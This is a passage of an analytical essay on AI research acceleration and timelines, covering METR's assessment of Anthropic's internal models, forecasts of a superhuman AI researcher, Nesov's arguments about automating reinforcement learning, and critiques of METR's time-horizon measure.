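Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. It said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of the research process, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can still fit other lines to the plotted scores and compare the scores with the public index, but they can't check the reasons for crediting AI with 80% of the acceleration, for ruling out training compute, or for expecting no bottleneck.

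Anthropic's public statements are not a good substitute. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

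People who reanalysed the visible scores disagree about whether they show a single jump, a faster pace, or both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest model family, with no lasting change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out, and notes that including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope also rises to 1.63 times its earlier value. A forecast should extend the higher slope but not repeat the jump, so on dprkay's reading the pace to extrapolate is lower than METR's main figure.

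The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for the change in a November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). When reasoning models arrived in 2024, the industry's best score on the public index began to rise about twice as fast, and the increase came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. Most of the credit would then belong to a training method and the people who scaled it up, and nothing in the record would suggest another acceleration.

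Nostalgebraist's view fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's 80% figure for October 2026, and the evidence that might settle the disagreement is redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, a steeper straight line is the better forecast.

A changing mix of companies can also produce an upward bend. Todd (2026) shows this with revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. An industry-wide capability line can likewise bend upward when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

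METR's horizon trend, which covers public models from several developers, shows no clear break to match Anthropic's. Growth since 2024 has stayed near tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. Starting from a two-hour horizon, halving that doubling time because of the Anthropic result would bring a 24-hour horizon forward from December 2027 to about June 2027. But that would apply one company's internal pace to an industry-wide trend, and it would double-count any part of the acceleration already included in the 3.6-month figure.

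### How much faster researchers must be working

A doubling of overall progress would mean a far larger change in research labour, and Cotra (2026) works out how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The calculation begins with effective compute. Because it is a product, the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic gains add. Let c be the part of normal growth that comes from training compute and a the part that comes from algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, and overall progress goes s times as fast, then algorithmic gains must come x times as fast, where

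s(c + a) = c + xa, and so x = s + (s − 1) × c/a.

When s is 2, x is 2 + c/a. If training compute normally supplies a third to a half of progress, this gives Cotra's estimate of roughly 2.5 to 3. The size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain, so Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 from then on.

Researchers can't find better algorithms by thought alone. They need compute to run experiments, and AI assistance does not give them more chips. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and assumes that labour L and experiment compute K matter equally:

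rate of algorithmic progress ∝ L^½ × K^½.

With K unchanged, doubling the rate of algorithmic gains takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, and later ones take more work. Before progress sped up, growth in hiring and compute made up for this. Companies still hire at about the old rate, so extra labour from AI has to keep growing to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, the uplift required today may be about ten, but she calls that figure very uncertain.

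The range of four to nine depends a good deal on the assumption that labour and compute are equally important. If labour's exponent is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the range becomes about three to six, and if it is 0.4, about six to 16. In the formula, more labour can also make up for scarce compute without limit, which may not hold if researchers have more ideas than they can test.

The result depends even more on METR's estimate. The next table applies the same steps, with training compute supplying a third to a half of normal progress and before any allowance for harder ideas:

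| Speed-up in overall progress due to AI | Speed-up in algorithmic gains | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4 to 6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

The speed-ups that would not have surprised METR thus range from what a useful assistant might provide to a complete change in how researchers work. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a time warp in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate.

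In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which supports the high end. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. The employees may also have been thinking of the tasks where AI helps most.

The gap between labour uplift and overall progress matters for automated skill training because building environments is mostly labour. If the uplift extends to that work, AI help could speed it up more than it speeds up the company's overall progress.

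### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

METR's result surprised the AI Futures Project. The group's previous forecast, less than three months old, gave a speed-up this large by November less than a 4% chance, even on the most aggressive settings. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had moved the forecast date for full automation of coding three to five years later, in large part because the group expected less help from AI before that point.

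Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, recalculated their timelines within a week of METR's publication. They estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. One of their methods uses a small model from Tom Davidson, who studies how AI progress could feed on itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI.

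| What the forecast extends | Curve | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems' research taste, at the recent pace of progress | Straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift, as staff report it | Exponential, so straight on a logarithmic axis | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Recent trend continued | Late 2027 |
| The factor by which each extra ECI point multiplies research uplift | Straight line for the factor, so uplift itself accelerates | July or December 2027 |
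| Davidson's toy model | Accelerating, on the assumption that the loop is strong enough | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, using only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | Simulated, with feedback | February 2027 (median) |

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Its date is July or September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the model's parameters. In the fourth row, taking staff reports of uplift at face value gives December. Assuming that AI contributed nothing meaningful a year ago gives July, because it makes the recent rise steeper.

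Much of this table still consists of straight-line forecasts. The methods based on research taste, labour uplift and automation levels leave out further speed-up from automation. They give early dates because they extend a recent, steeper stretch of data. The fourth method includes part of this feedback from automation, since it lets each gain in capability add more labour than the last. Only Davidson's model and the full AI Futures Model explicitly let automation change the pace of later progress.

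Comparing the first and last rows shows roughly how much the feedback matters. The full model's median is five to seven months earlier than the simple line for research taste. Feedback explains only part of that gap, because the full model also tends to start from better research taste, about that of a median human researcher in September 2026. Most of the move into 2027 therefore comes from the steeper recent slope and would remain even if the feedback were weak.

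The February date is the most fragile. To get it, the forecasters discard every simulated run that does not match the estimated speed-up, which on their earlier settings was nearly all of them. The remaining runs have unusual parameters, and if METR's estimate is too high, the filter keeps the wrong ones. The date moves later when the forecasters also require a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because the remaining runs then tend to grow more slowly. A February date also gives AI systems very little time to go from "signs of life" to replacing a research staff.

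The slowest method's date, mid-2028, could be wrong in either direction. It would be too early if employees overstate how much AI helps them, but Lifland and colleagues also see reasons to think that an exponential is too conservative, which would make the date too late. The six methods give roughly similar dates, but most of them use data from Anthropic, so the dates are not fully independent evidence.

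Taking everything together, all the forecasters expect SAR to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Patel (2026) also shortened his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030, with AI matching the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He cites METR's assessment among his reasons, so his change of mind adds little independent support to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes a similar warning of very rapid progress from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

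Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and as only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more compute. Whether progress keeps accelerating matters greatly for what happens after automation, but the date of automated skill training depends mainly on the pace of progress before then.

SAR is harder to reach than automated skill training, since a company that no longer needed human researchers would hardly need people to build its environments. If these forecasts are right, automated skill training should therefore arrive by about mid-2028 at the latest, and most of the methods put that limit in 2027 or earlier. These dates overlap with the straight-line dates for Greenblatt's threshold, June to December 2027. If a SAR arrived in February, AI systems would have taken over the whole research process before the horizon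 trend predicts they will reliably do three-day tasks.

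## The view that the trend does not show where the threshold lies

A forecaster could correctly predict every time horizon for the next three years and still not know when AI systems will train their own skills, because the date also depends on how long a horizon that work requires. Greenblatt could only guess at that length. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly comments on AI timelines on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2025 and 2026 that the decisive change lies in a part of the training process that the usual graphs leave out.

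### Why RLVR is the step to watch

In March 2026, Nesov wrote in the comments under *Sparks of RSI?* that RLVR is the only training method that currently gives language models a wide variety of deep skills. The post was about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

Nesov's evidence comes mostly from mathematics. RLVR was enough for gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, even with DeepSeek-V3, a fairly small Chinese model. Pretraining alone looked much weaker. He concluded from the best models of late 2025 that pretraining at 2026 scale would not produce AGI by itself.

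Nesov explains the difference using psychology's distinction between fluid intelligence, which is the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill. RLVR builds crystallised skill, which looks like fluid intelligence as long as a problem resembles the practice tasks. On less similar problems, the model relies on what it learned in pretraining. People can often reason well about a subject before they know much about it, but on his account language models can't. Their abilities are therefore jagged, depending on which topics someone has built training environments for.

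One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that pretraining supplies the components of intelligence but connects them badly, and that reinforcement learning teaches the model to use them well. Habits such as splitting up a problem and checking one's work help with many tasks, especially long ones. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds about 61% of the time. If such habits carry over widely, companies need fewer new environments than Nesov's account implies.

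The word "only" in Nesov's claim applies to language models and to skills that no model has yet. It does not cover distillation, which can copy a deep skill that another model already has, or game-playing programs, which have long learned chess by playing themselves and searching through possible moves.

For those skills, people still have to set up the practice. Nesov calls this work part of "routine AI R&D", meaning that it follows a known procedure and doesn't invent a new one. He thinks AI systems could learn this work the way they learn other things. Researchers would use RLVR to teach models to apply RLVR, and the models would then add further skills themselves.

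Nesov gives the example of an AI system working through a textbook. The system identifies a confusing point and turns it into a task with a checkable answer. Training on that task improves its understanding, so it can identify harder problems in the next chapter. At each stage, it must be able to pose a problem and recognise a solution before it can solve the problem itself. The process could continue for a long time in a subject with many exercises. It would work less well where nobody can write a reliable check, and Nesov accepts that this may limit what automated RLVR can teach.

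METR's horizon graph doesn't show whether people or AI systems built a model's training environments. Suppose two companies release models with the same 24-hour horizon, but thousands of people built the training environments at the first company and AI systems built them at the second. The two models would appear at the same height on the graph, although only the second company has reached the milestone.

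A steeper line does not reveal the difference either. In 2025, Nesov suggested that time horizons had recently grown faster because companies were raising the compute they spent on RLVR towards the level they spent on pretraining. If the speed-up stopped soon, it would have moved the older trend forward by less than a year. METR's November figures show that it continued, so the version of his explanation in which the speed-up was a one-off looks wrong. But greater use of human-built practice can still steepen the line, even if none of the building is automated.

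### Why learning after release would not replace it

If models could learn deep skills on the job, companies would not need to automate RLVR. Nesov doubts that the forms of continual learning likely to arrive soon will allow this. He guesses they will mostly give models a much longer working context, so that a model can keep using what it has read. The model would then learn about as well as it already does from a prompt, which is not well enough to become strong at chess.

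Current chips could give each user enough memory to store learned skills, so storage is not the obstacle. Nesov estimates that a current Nvidia chip costs about $3.40 an hour, so $10 pays for roughly 10,600 seconds. The chip can read 8 terabytes from memory each second, so in that time it could read 85 gigabytes a million times. For an extra $10 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), each user could therefore have 85 gigabytes of private, changeable memory. That is as large as some smaller language models and could hold many kinds of skills.

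Developers lack a way to train a model to write skills into that memory as effectively as RLVR writes them into its weights. Pretraining teaches some ability to learn from context, but nobody has made learning from context nearly as effective as RLVR. A new training method could change this, and Nesov's conclusion depends on nobody developing one soon.

Others give continual learning more weight. One reader expected it to lengthen time horizons dramatically. A commenter on *Sparks of RSI?* said the lack of it was the clear limit on self-improvement, because models forget too quickly to make much progress in one run. Nesov agrees that continual learning would be valuable and bring in a lot of revenue, but denies that it makes AGI more likely in 2026 to 2028 unless the system learns by applying RLVR to itself.

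Better memory could help a model finish a week-long software project without making it any better at acquiring a new deep skill. The model's horizon would jump, and forecasts that use horizons to date automated skill training would wrongly move earlier.

Nesov expects RLVR to be automated first inside AI companies, while they train the next model. A system that had to do this after release would need to learn from less data and fit its training around a service in which millions of people share the same weights.

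### Room for a billion tasks

Nesov has estimated how much practice a company could afford if people did not have to write the tasks:

1. One gigawatt of AI computing capacity costs about $12 billion a year, so three months cost $3 billion.
2. A million tokens of output from a large model might cost $10, so $3 billion pays for 300 trillion tokens.
3. An attempt at a task might take 20,000 tokens. Sixteen attempts come to about 300,000.
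4. Dividing 300 trillion by 300,000 gives one billion tasks.

Greenblatt's figures in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* show that a billion tasks is far more than people could write by hand. For $1 billion, a company could buy 10 million environments at $100 each, which pays for about an hour of a decent software engineer's time. At $10,000 each, it could buy 100,000. Spending an hour on each of a billion tasks would take half a million engineers a year and cost $100 billion.

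However, one environment may hold many tasks. Greenblatt expects engineers to make many similar environments at once. If 10 million environments each held 100 tasks, they would supply a billion tasks for $1 billion. Copies of websites can also hold many tasks, and SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A billion dollars would buy 50,000 copies at about $20,000 each, and each copy would need 20,000 tasks to make a billion in total. A model can practise many different orders on a copy of a food-delivery site, but it would be learning very little from each new order long before it reached 20,000.

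Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* makes this objection to mass production in general. Generating tasks in bulk makes them less varied and their scores less informative, so the company predicted that AI developers would come to prefer fewer, more expensive tasks. Mechanize has an interest in that conclusion, but its point about repetition is sound. Nesov's billion measures how much practice would fit in the budget, not how many useful tasks exist.

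The estimate also depends heavily on the length of a task. Nesov's figures imply $3 of compute per task, which suits a short problem. For difficult software work, Greenblatt guessed $10 to $1,000. Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 assumes that each task is used five times, with 64 attempts each time, and that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million.

| Estimate | Compute per task | Tasks that $3 billion would cover |
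|---|---|---|
| Nesov | $3 | 1 billion |
| Greenblatt, low end | $10 | 300 million |
| Greenblatt, high end | $1,000 | 3 million |
| Mechanize | $2,400 | 1.25 million |

How much automated task-writing would help depends on the cost of writing a task relative to the cost of training on it. If training on a task costs $3 and writing it costs $100, free tasks would let the company train on more than 30 times as many for the same budget. If training costs $2,400 and writing costs at most $2,000, as in the prices Barber and Denain usually heard, free tasks would less than double the number. Automated task-writing could therefore produce a sudden gain on short problems that are cheap to check. For the day-long software tasks that METR now uses, compute would soon become the limit.

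Besides covering the cost, people have to think of the skills to train. Nesov expects a very large set of tasks, chosen by a general method, to fill in some of the gaps that make models jagged. Extra tasks in areas that companies already cover would do much less.

### When quantity turns into quality

No calculation of this kind can show how many tasks would be enough. Nesov puts most of his probability of AGI on unknown breakthroughs and on what he calls quantity becoming quality, when scaling up a familiar method takes it further than anyone had good reason to expect. Nothing obvious identifies the necessary scale before developers reach it. RLVR is a recent example. Nesov says he learned only after mid-2025 that it could succeed at Olympiad mathematics with a fairly small model.

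Automated RLVR could behave the same way. Ten million machine-written tasks might produce a slightly better programmer, while a billion might produce a system that can learn most subjects it encounters, or just a better programmer. A graph of past horizons can't show which would happen, because no company has trained on that many tasks.

Nesov therefore looks at when companies will have enough compute to try new things. Some advances come quickly once the compute exists, because the idea was easy and only the scale was missing. Others take several more years because people first need to invent something. In both cases AGI is most likely during a period of fast compute growth or shortly afterwards. He expected each leading company's compute to keep growing two- to fourfold a year until 2029.

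In March 2026, this gave him a median of 2032 to 2033 for AGI or RSI. He assigned about 10% to 2026 and 2027 together, then about 10% a year through 2032, with notably lower chances from then to 2038 and lower ones still after that. If each 10% is the chance of arrival in a period when AGI has not arrived before it, the total grows like this:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
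| 2027 | 10% |
| 2028 | 19% |
| 2029 | 27% |
| 2030 | 34% |
| 2031 | 41% |
| 2032 | 47% |

A further 6% chance in 2033 would bring the total to 50%, which matches his median. His earlier estimate was similar, with about a 10% chance for 2025 to 2027 and a median around the mid-2030s, and he said his timelines had not notably changed overall.

These are not probabilities for automated skill training. Nesov thinks it is the most likely cause of AGI if AGI comes by 2027, but says that having a clearer idea of the cause did not make AGI by then more likely. AI systems might also train their own skills for some time without becoming AGI.

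Nesov came closer to dating the milestone itself in a later comment, written after Anthropic had introduced its Mythos models. He suggested that the models of 2028 and 2029, with around 100 trillion weights, might well be able to carry out every routine step of AI research. That is up to two years later than the updated straight-line dates for Greenblatt's threshold. He based this estimate on how capability had grown with model size across Anthropic's product line, so it is also an extrapolation, but over model size instead of time.

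A drawback of forecasting a steady yearly chance of AGI is that the forecast is hard to contradict. He gave 2028 a 10% chance, so whether or not AGI arrives that year, the result would do little to show he was wrong. The straight-line forecast is easier to prove wrong. If the 80% horizon passes 24 hours in 2027 and people are still building most environments two years later, Greenblatt's guess about the threshold will have been too low.

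### The objection to task length as a concept

Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, doubts that “horizon length” is a coherent quantity. This objection to the extrapolation differs from Nesov's, which is that the horizon graph leaves out the event that matters.

People take a long time over things for very different reasons. Claude Shannon spent about five years developing information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but that does not mean the voyage was three-fifths as difficult. A time horizon also doesn't seem a good way to describe what made Isaac Newton unusually productive. If duration does not rank human achievements by difficulty, Scholl sees little reason to think that it ranks AI abilities that way.

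One commenter thought this was the wrong test because AI systems have different limits from people. For example, working memory accounts for much of the variation in human ability but might explain little among minds that all had plenty of it. By the same reasoning, horizon length might be useful for comparing AI systems even if it is useless for comparing scientists. Scholl answered that people still provide nearly all the evidence about capable agents.

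Scholl also argues that benchmarks favour what AI systems already do well. Benchmark tasks need precise instructions and an automatic check, and companies can train models on such tasks. The problems that benchmarks leave out are often hard because nobody yet knows what a solution would look like.

This criticism fits Nesov's argument. The tasks on METR's graph resemble the ones people can most easily build RL environments for. Someone who builds an environment for a neglected skill has no existing check to use and has to decide what counts as success. A model might therefore do very well on the graph's tasks but still be poor at writing the checks that automated skill training depends on.

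Scholl compares the forecasts to predicting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records, and to judging someone's ability to discover new mathematics by how well they shop for groceries. The second comparison is less convincing now because, according to Patel, an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours in the autumn of 2026. Scholl had allowed for this by noting that some famous open problems are unusual in having clear criteria for a solution. But Patel points out that AI research also has clear criteria, because companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models better.

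Developers can test a new environment in a similar way, by training a model on it and seeing whether the model improves on fresh problems. The test is slow and expensive, and someone has to supply the fresh problems, but it gives AI systems a way to practise building environments. Scholl's objection is therefore weaker for this work than for founding a new science.

Another commenter defended the trend as an empirical finding. Researchers trust scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training to its errors in predicting text, without a full theory of why they hold. METR's trend might deserve the same trust, particularly since later work found exponential growth in other fields, at varying rates. Scholl thought that scaling laws were better supported by evidence, and that even their implications for timelines were unclear. But Scholl granted that a measure can predict well without corresponding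 to anything fundamental.

The comparison with scaling laws supports extending the line, but it also shows that the line alone does not locate the threshold. Developers can use a scaling law to forecast a model's average prediction error before training begins, but they cannot tell from the law alone how low the error must be before the model can do some new kind of work. They usually find that out by testing the finished model. A third participant in the discussion made a similar distinction, saying that the evidence gave some support to doubling times of less than ten months in many fields, but almost none to any claim about how well AI would do at a given date on abilities unlike those METR tested.

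Greenblatt's later forecasts show that the trend and the threshold are only loosely connected. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from 2026, he expected AI systems to reach a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of that year on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. One working year is more than 80 times his old 24-hour threshold, though at lower reliability. Yet he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, up from about 15%. Fully automated research is a higher bar than building environments, but he evidently did not think that a very long horizon on easily checked tasks would settle what else AI systems could do.

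### Whether people would see it coming

The best reply to Nesov is that there may be warning signs before the threshold, even if nobody can say in advance where it lies. This reply builds on Greenblatt's point that AI systems will help people make mediocre environments before they make excellent ones alone. Forecasters can therefore watch the work shift from people to AI systems.

*Sparks of RSI?* compared agents that were already improving themselves a little to sparks in a dry forest. The agents had achieved nothing very impressive, but on many tasks, models have gone from scoring 1–3% to scoring high within a couple of versions. Nesov replied that most sparks go out or never matter, and that the one to watch is the automation of routine research. In both views, the decisive ability would have weak early forms, but Nesov also specifies which early forms are relevant.

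*Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes AI agents speeding up every part of making RL environments, starting with the interview of the human expert. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" over 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, compared with under 1% in February.

Even these numbers do not give a firm date. If the rise of 25 percentage points in six months continued in a straight line, the figure would reach 90% around the end of 2027. But the adoption of new tools often follows an S-shaped curve, and one drawn through the same two points reaches 90% by about February 2027. Two points cannot show which curve is right, and the choice of 90% is also arbitrary.

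The remaining tenth may also matter more than its size suggests. If AI systems did 90% of the labour of adding a skill, while people still chose the skills and judged the results, the same staff could produce at most ten times as much. If AI systems also did the last 10%, staff time would stop being a limit, and output could grow until compute ran short. The final step would look small on a graph of the share automated, but the amount of new training might rise enormously. The change would be more gradual if AI systems first did the last jobs badly and people corrected them less and less over several versions.

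Nesov himself assumes some warning in his forecast. He gave 2026 and 2027 combined only as much probability as each later year, because he thought the very near future was visible enough to suggest AGI was probably not happening yet.

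## What the vertical axis measures, and how far the date moves with it

The dates for Greenblatt's 24-hour threshold, June to December 2027, depend on using the hours on METR's vertical axis to measure what AI systems can do. Hours seem a good unit because they have a true zero and 20 hours is twice ten hours, whereas a test score of 20 does not show twice the ability of a score of ten. The trend line also depends on how people chose the tasks, timed them and fitted the curves. Other reasonable choices give different lines, which shift the date by anything from weeks to more than a year.

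### The same models on two scales

On a linear axis, the leading models' ECI scores climb gently, by 14 points a year since September 2024, which suggests steady improvement. The same models' time horizons, plotted the same way, stay near zero for years and then rise so sharply that progress looks explosive.

A plot of the index looks nearly the same as a plot of the horizon on a logarithmic scale, because each doubling of the horizon goes with about four points on the index. According to the growth rates given earlier, the index rose by 6 points a year before 2024 while the horizon roughly tripled each year, which is 1.6 doublings. Since then, the index has risen by 14 points a year and the horizon has grown about tenfold each year, which is 3.3 doublings.

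METR's own test results have the same relation. In the discussion under *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the data behind the graph, a commenter gives the share of METR's tasks that three models of 2025 passed: 66% for OpenAI's o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Their horizons were 94, 138 and 289 minutes, so nine points of score went with a tripling. Across all the models, about six points go with one doubling. If S is the total score in percentage points, the horizon is roughly

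h = h₀ × 2^(S/6).

If the score rises by the same number of points each year, the horizon then grows exponentially. Someone who plotted only the scores could say that enormous investment in 2025 raised them by about ten points.

*How to game the METR plot* tested how much the horizon adds to the score. Its author calculated horizons from each model's overall accuracy, ignoring which tasks it had passed and assuming the same steepness for every success curve. These horizons also followed a straight line on the logarithmic axis, and the author suspected that METR's logistic curve was producing the trend almost by definition. A METR employee replied by fitting a cruder curve to each model, and the horizons still grew exponentially. Another reader used local averages instead of assuming a particular curve, and got a similar line with wider intervals. The author then largely dropped the suspicion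 about the curve.

According to the METR employee, the trend arises because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length and models' scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate. The people who built the test chose how to spread the tasks, but the steady rise in scores is a finding about AI, since scores could have stalled.

The same number of added hours can represent different gains in ability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes on METR's corrected figures, and Opus 4.6, less than three months later, had 719. Measured in hours, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. One of METR's authors defends the logarithmic scale with the example of a shopping trip, which consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each harder kind of task is likewise made of several easier ones, the time multiplies at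 every step up. The same author doubts that doubling the horizon doubles a model's usefulness. People have to step in half as often, but each time they face more unfamiliar code and more complicated failures, so the gain on long tasks might be only a factor of 1.2.

The ECI does not settle which scale is right, because its spacing also comes from an assumption. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The order of the models is fairly secure, but other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well and would change the size of the gaps between models.

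The choice of scale matters most when a forecaster extends the line. A horizon that goes from 2.7 to 27 hours in a year has grown tenfold, or by about 24 hours. If it keeps growing by the same factor each year, it reaches 167 hours, a working month, in another nine or ten months, but if it keeps adding the same number of hours, that takes nearly six years. METR's past data rule out the second pattern, so a forecaster can't choose the scale arbitrarily, but the trend may not stay straight on a logarithmic scale.

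The mix of tasks can also bend the trend line. METR's first set combined 66 one-step tasks, which take a person seconds, with longer tasks that have many steps. If a model's reliability on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises by five points on one-step tasks, but from 35% to 60% on ten-step tasks. A constant rate of improvement therefore looks faster once the leading models have mastered the short tasks. That happened around 2024, when the horizon began to grow faster. The ECI sped up at about the same time and may have a similar problem, because many new reasoning benchmarks released then separate models more sharply than older ones do.

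This explanation is unproven. If true, it would weaken the claim that AI progress itself sped up in 2024, but it would barely change the projected date. The tasks still ahead are also long, so the steeper line would still be the one to extend.

### Few long tasks, and fewer timed ones

During 2025, the longest measured horizon went from about one hour to nearly five. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the set METR was using. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early that year, passed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the essay suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on such material for safety reasons. The topics of the tasks were public, so a company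 could also have lengthened its models' horizons, deliberately or not, by buying practice tasks in a few fields.

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 set, so most of the lengths at the top are estimates. According to METR (2026), 80% of single timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks that look longest are often ones whose length was overestimated, so the lengths at the top of the scale are probably too high. When METR tried to correct for this, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 25% to 40%, but METR could not rule out a correction of zero or of 60%.

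METR's January revision of its task set also made the trend steeper. The revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. With older models lower and newer ones higher, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. At that faster rate, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month about three months sooner.

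The intervals for single models are very wide. METR's reply to its critics, written by a co-author of the original paper, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The co-author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although the later model was obviously better.

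The METR author replies that the slope was always what mattered, and that over a range of several orders of magnitude it makes little difference whether GPT-2 could handle half-second or three-second tasks. This defends the long-run trend well but the 2027 dates less well, because they depend on the slope of the last two or three years. In the same reply, the author passes on a colleague's warning that a systematic error in the lengths of the long tasks could distort the estimate of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

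By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because its task set contained nothing longer than 30 hours. The 27-hour figure that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November comes from an updated set. According to Newsroom America, the new set includes more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original. This eases the shortage of long tasks, though very long tasks are the hardest to time.

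### Who did the timing, and on what kind of work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human timings are too poor to support any conclusion. METR recruited about 140 engineers, mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and had roughly three successful timings per task in the main collection. It paid the engineers by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most may have had more to gain by working slowly. They were also new to the work. On problems from METR's own code, the code's maintainers were five to 18 times as fast as the hired engineers.

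METR accepts that top engineers would finish the tasks faster, but some errors make its estimates of task length too short. For example, it leaves out failed human attempts, and counting them would lengthen the estimates.

If every task length is wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but keeps its slope. Witkin's more serious argument is that the factor may grow with task length, because expertise saves little time on a very short task and perhaps a great deal on a long one. Suppose experts are five times as fast on one-hour tasks and 18 times as fast on 16-hour tasks, so that those tasks take them 12 minutes and 53 minutes. Going from the first to the second is then 2.2 doublings instead of four, and a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 6.7. This example is invented. The 5- and 18-fold figures are real, but they do not show that the advantage grows with length in this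 way.

Witkin also worries that models have seen the answers, since about a third of the main collection's tasks had public solutions. When METR removed every public task, the 50% horizon changed by no more than 10% for most models, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that fall came from removing a handful of machine-learning tasks at which the model was very good, so a few tasks had a large effect on its estimate. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and METR regards the scores as genuine.

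METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained and automatically checked, they seldom punish a single mistake, and none requires cooperation with anyone. Witkin points out that no model in METR's 2025 paper succeeded on even 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are long out of date, but METR also reports that success drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. METR says in its reply to critics that this is hard to fix because any task a program can grade can also serve as an RL environment. Testers who want gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities therefore have to build more realistic environments than the AI companies do.

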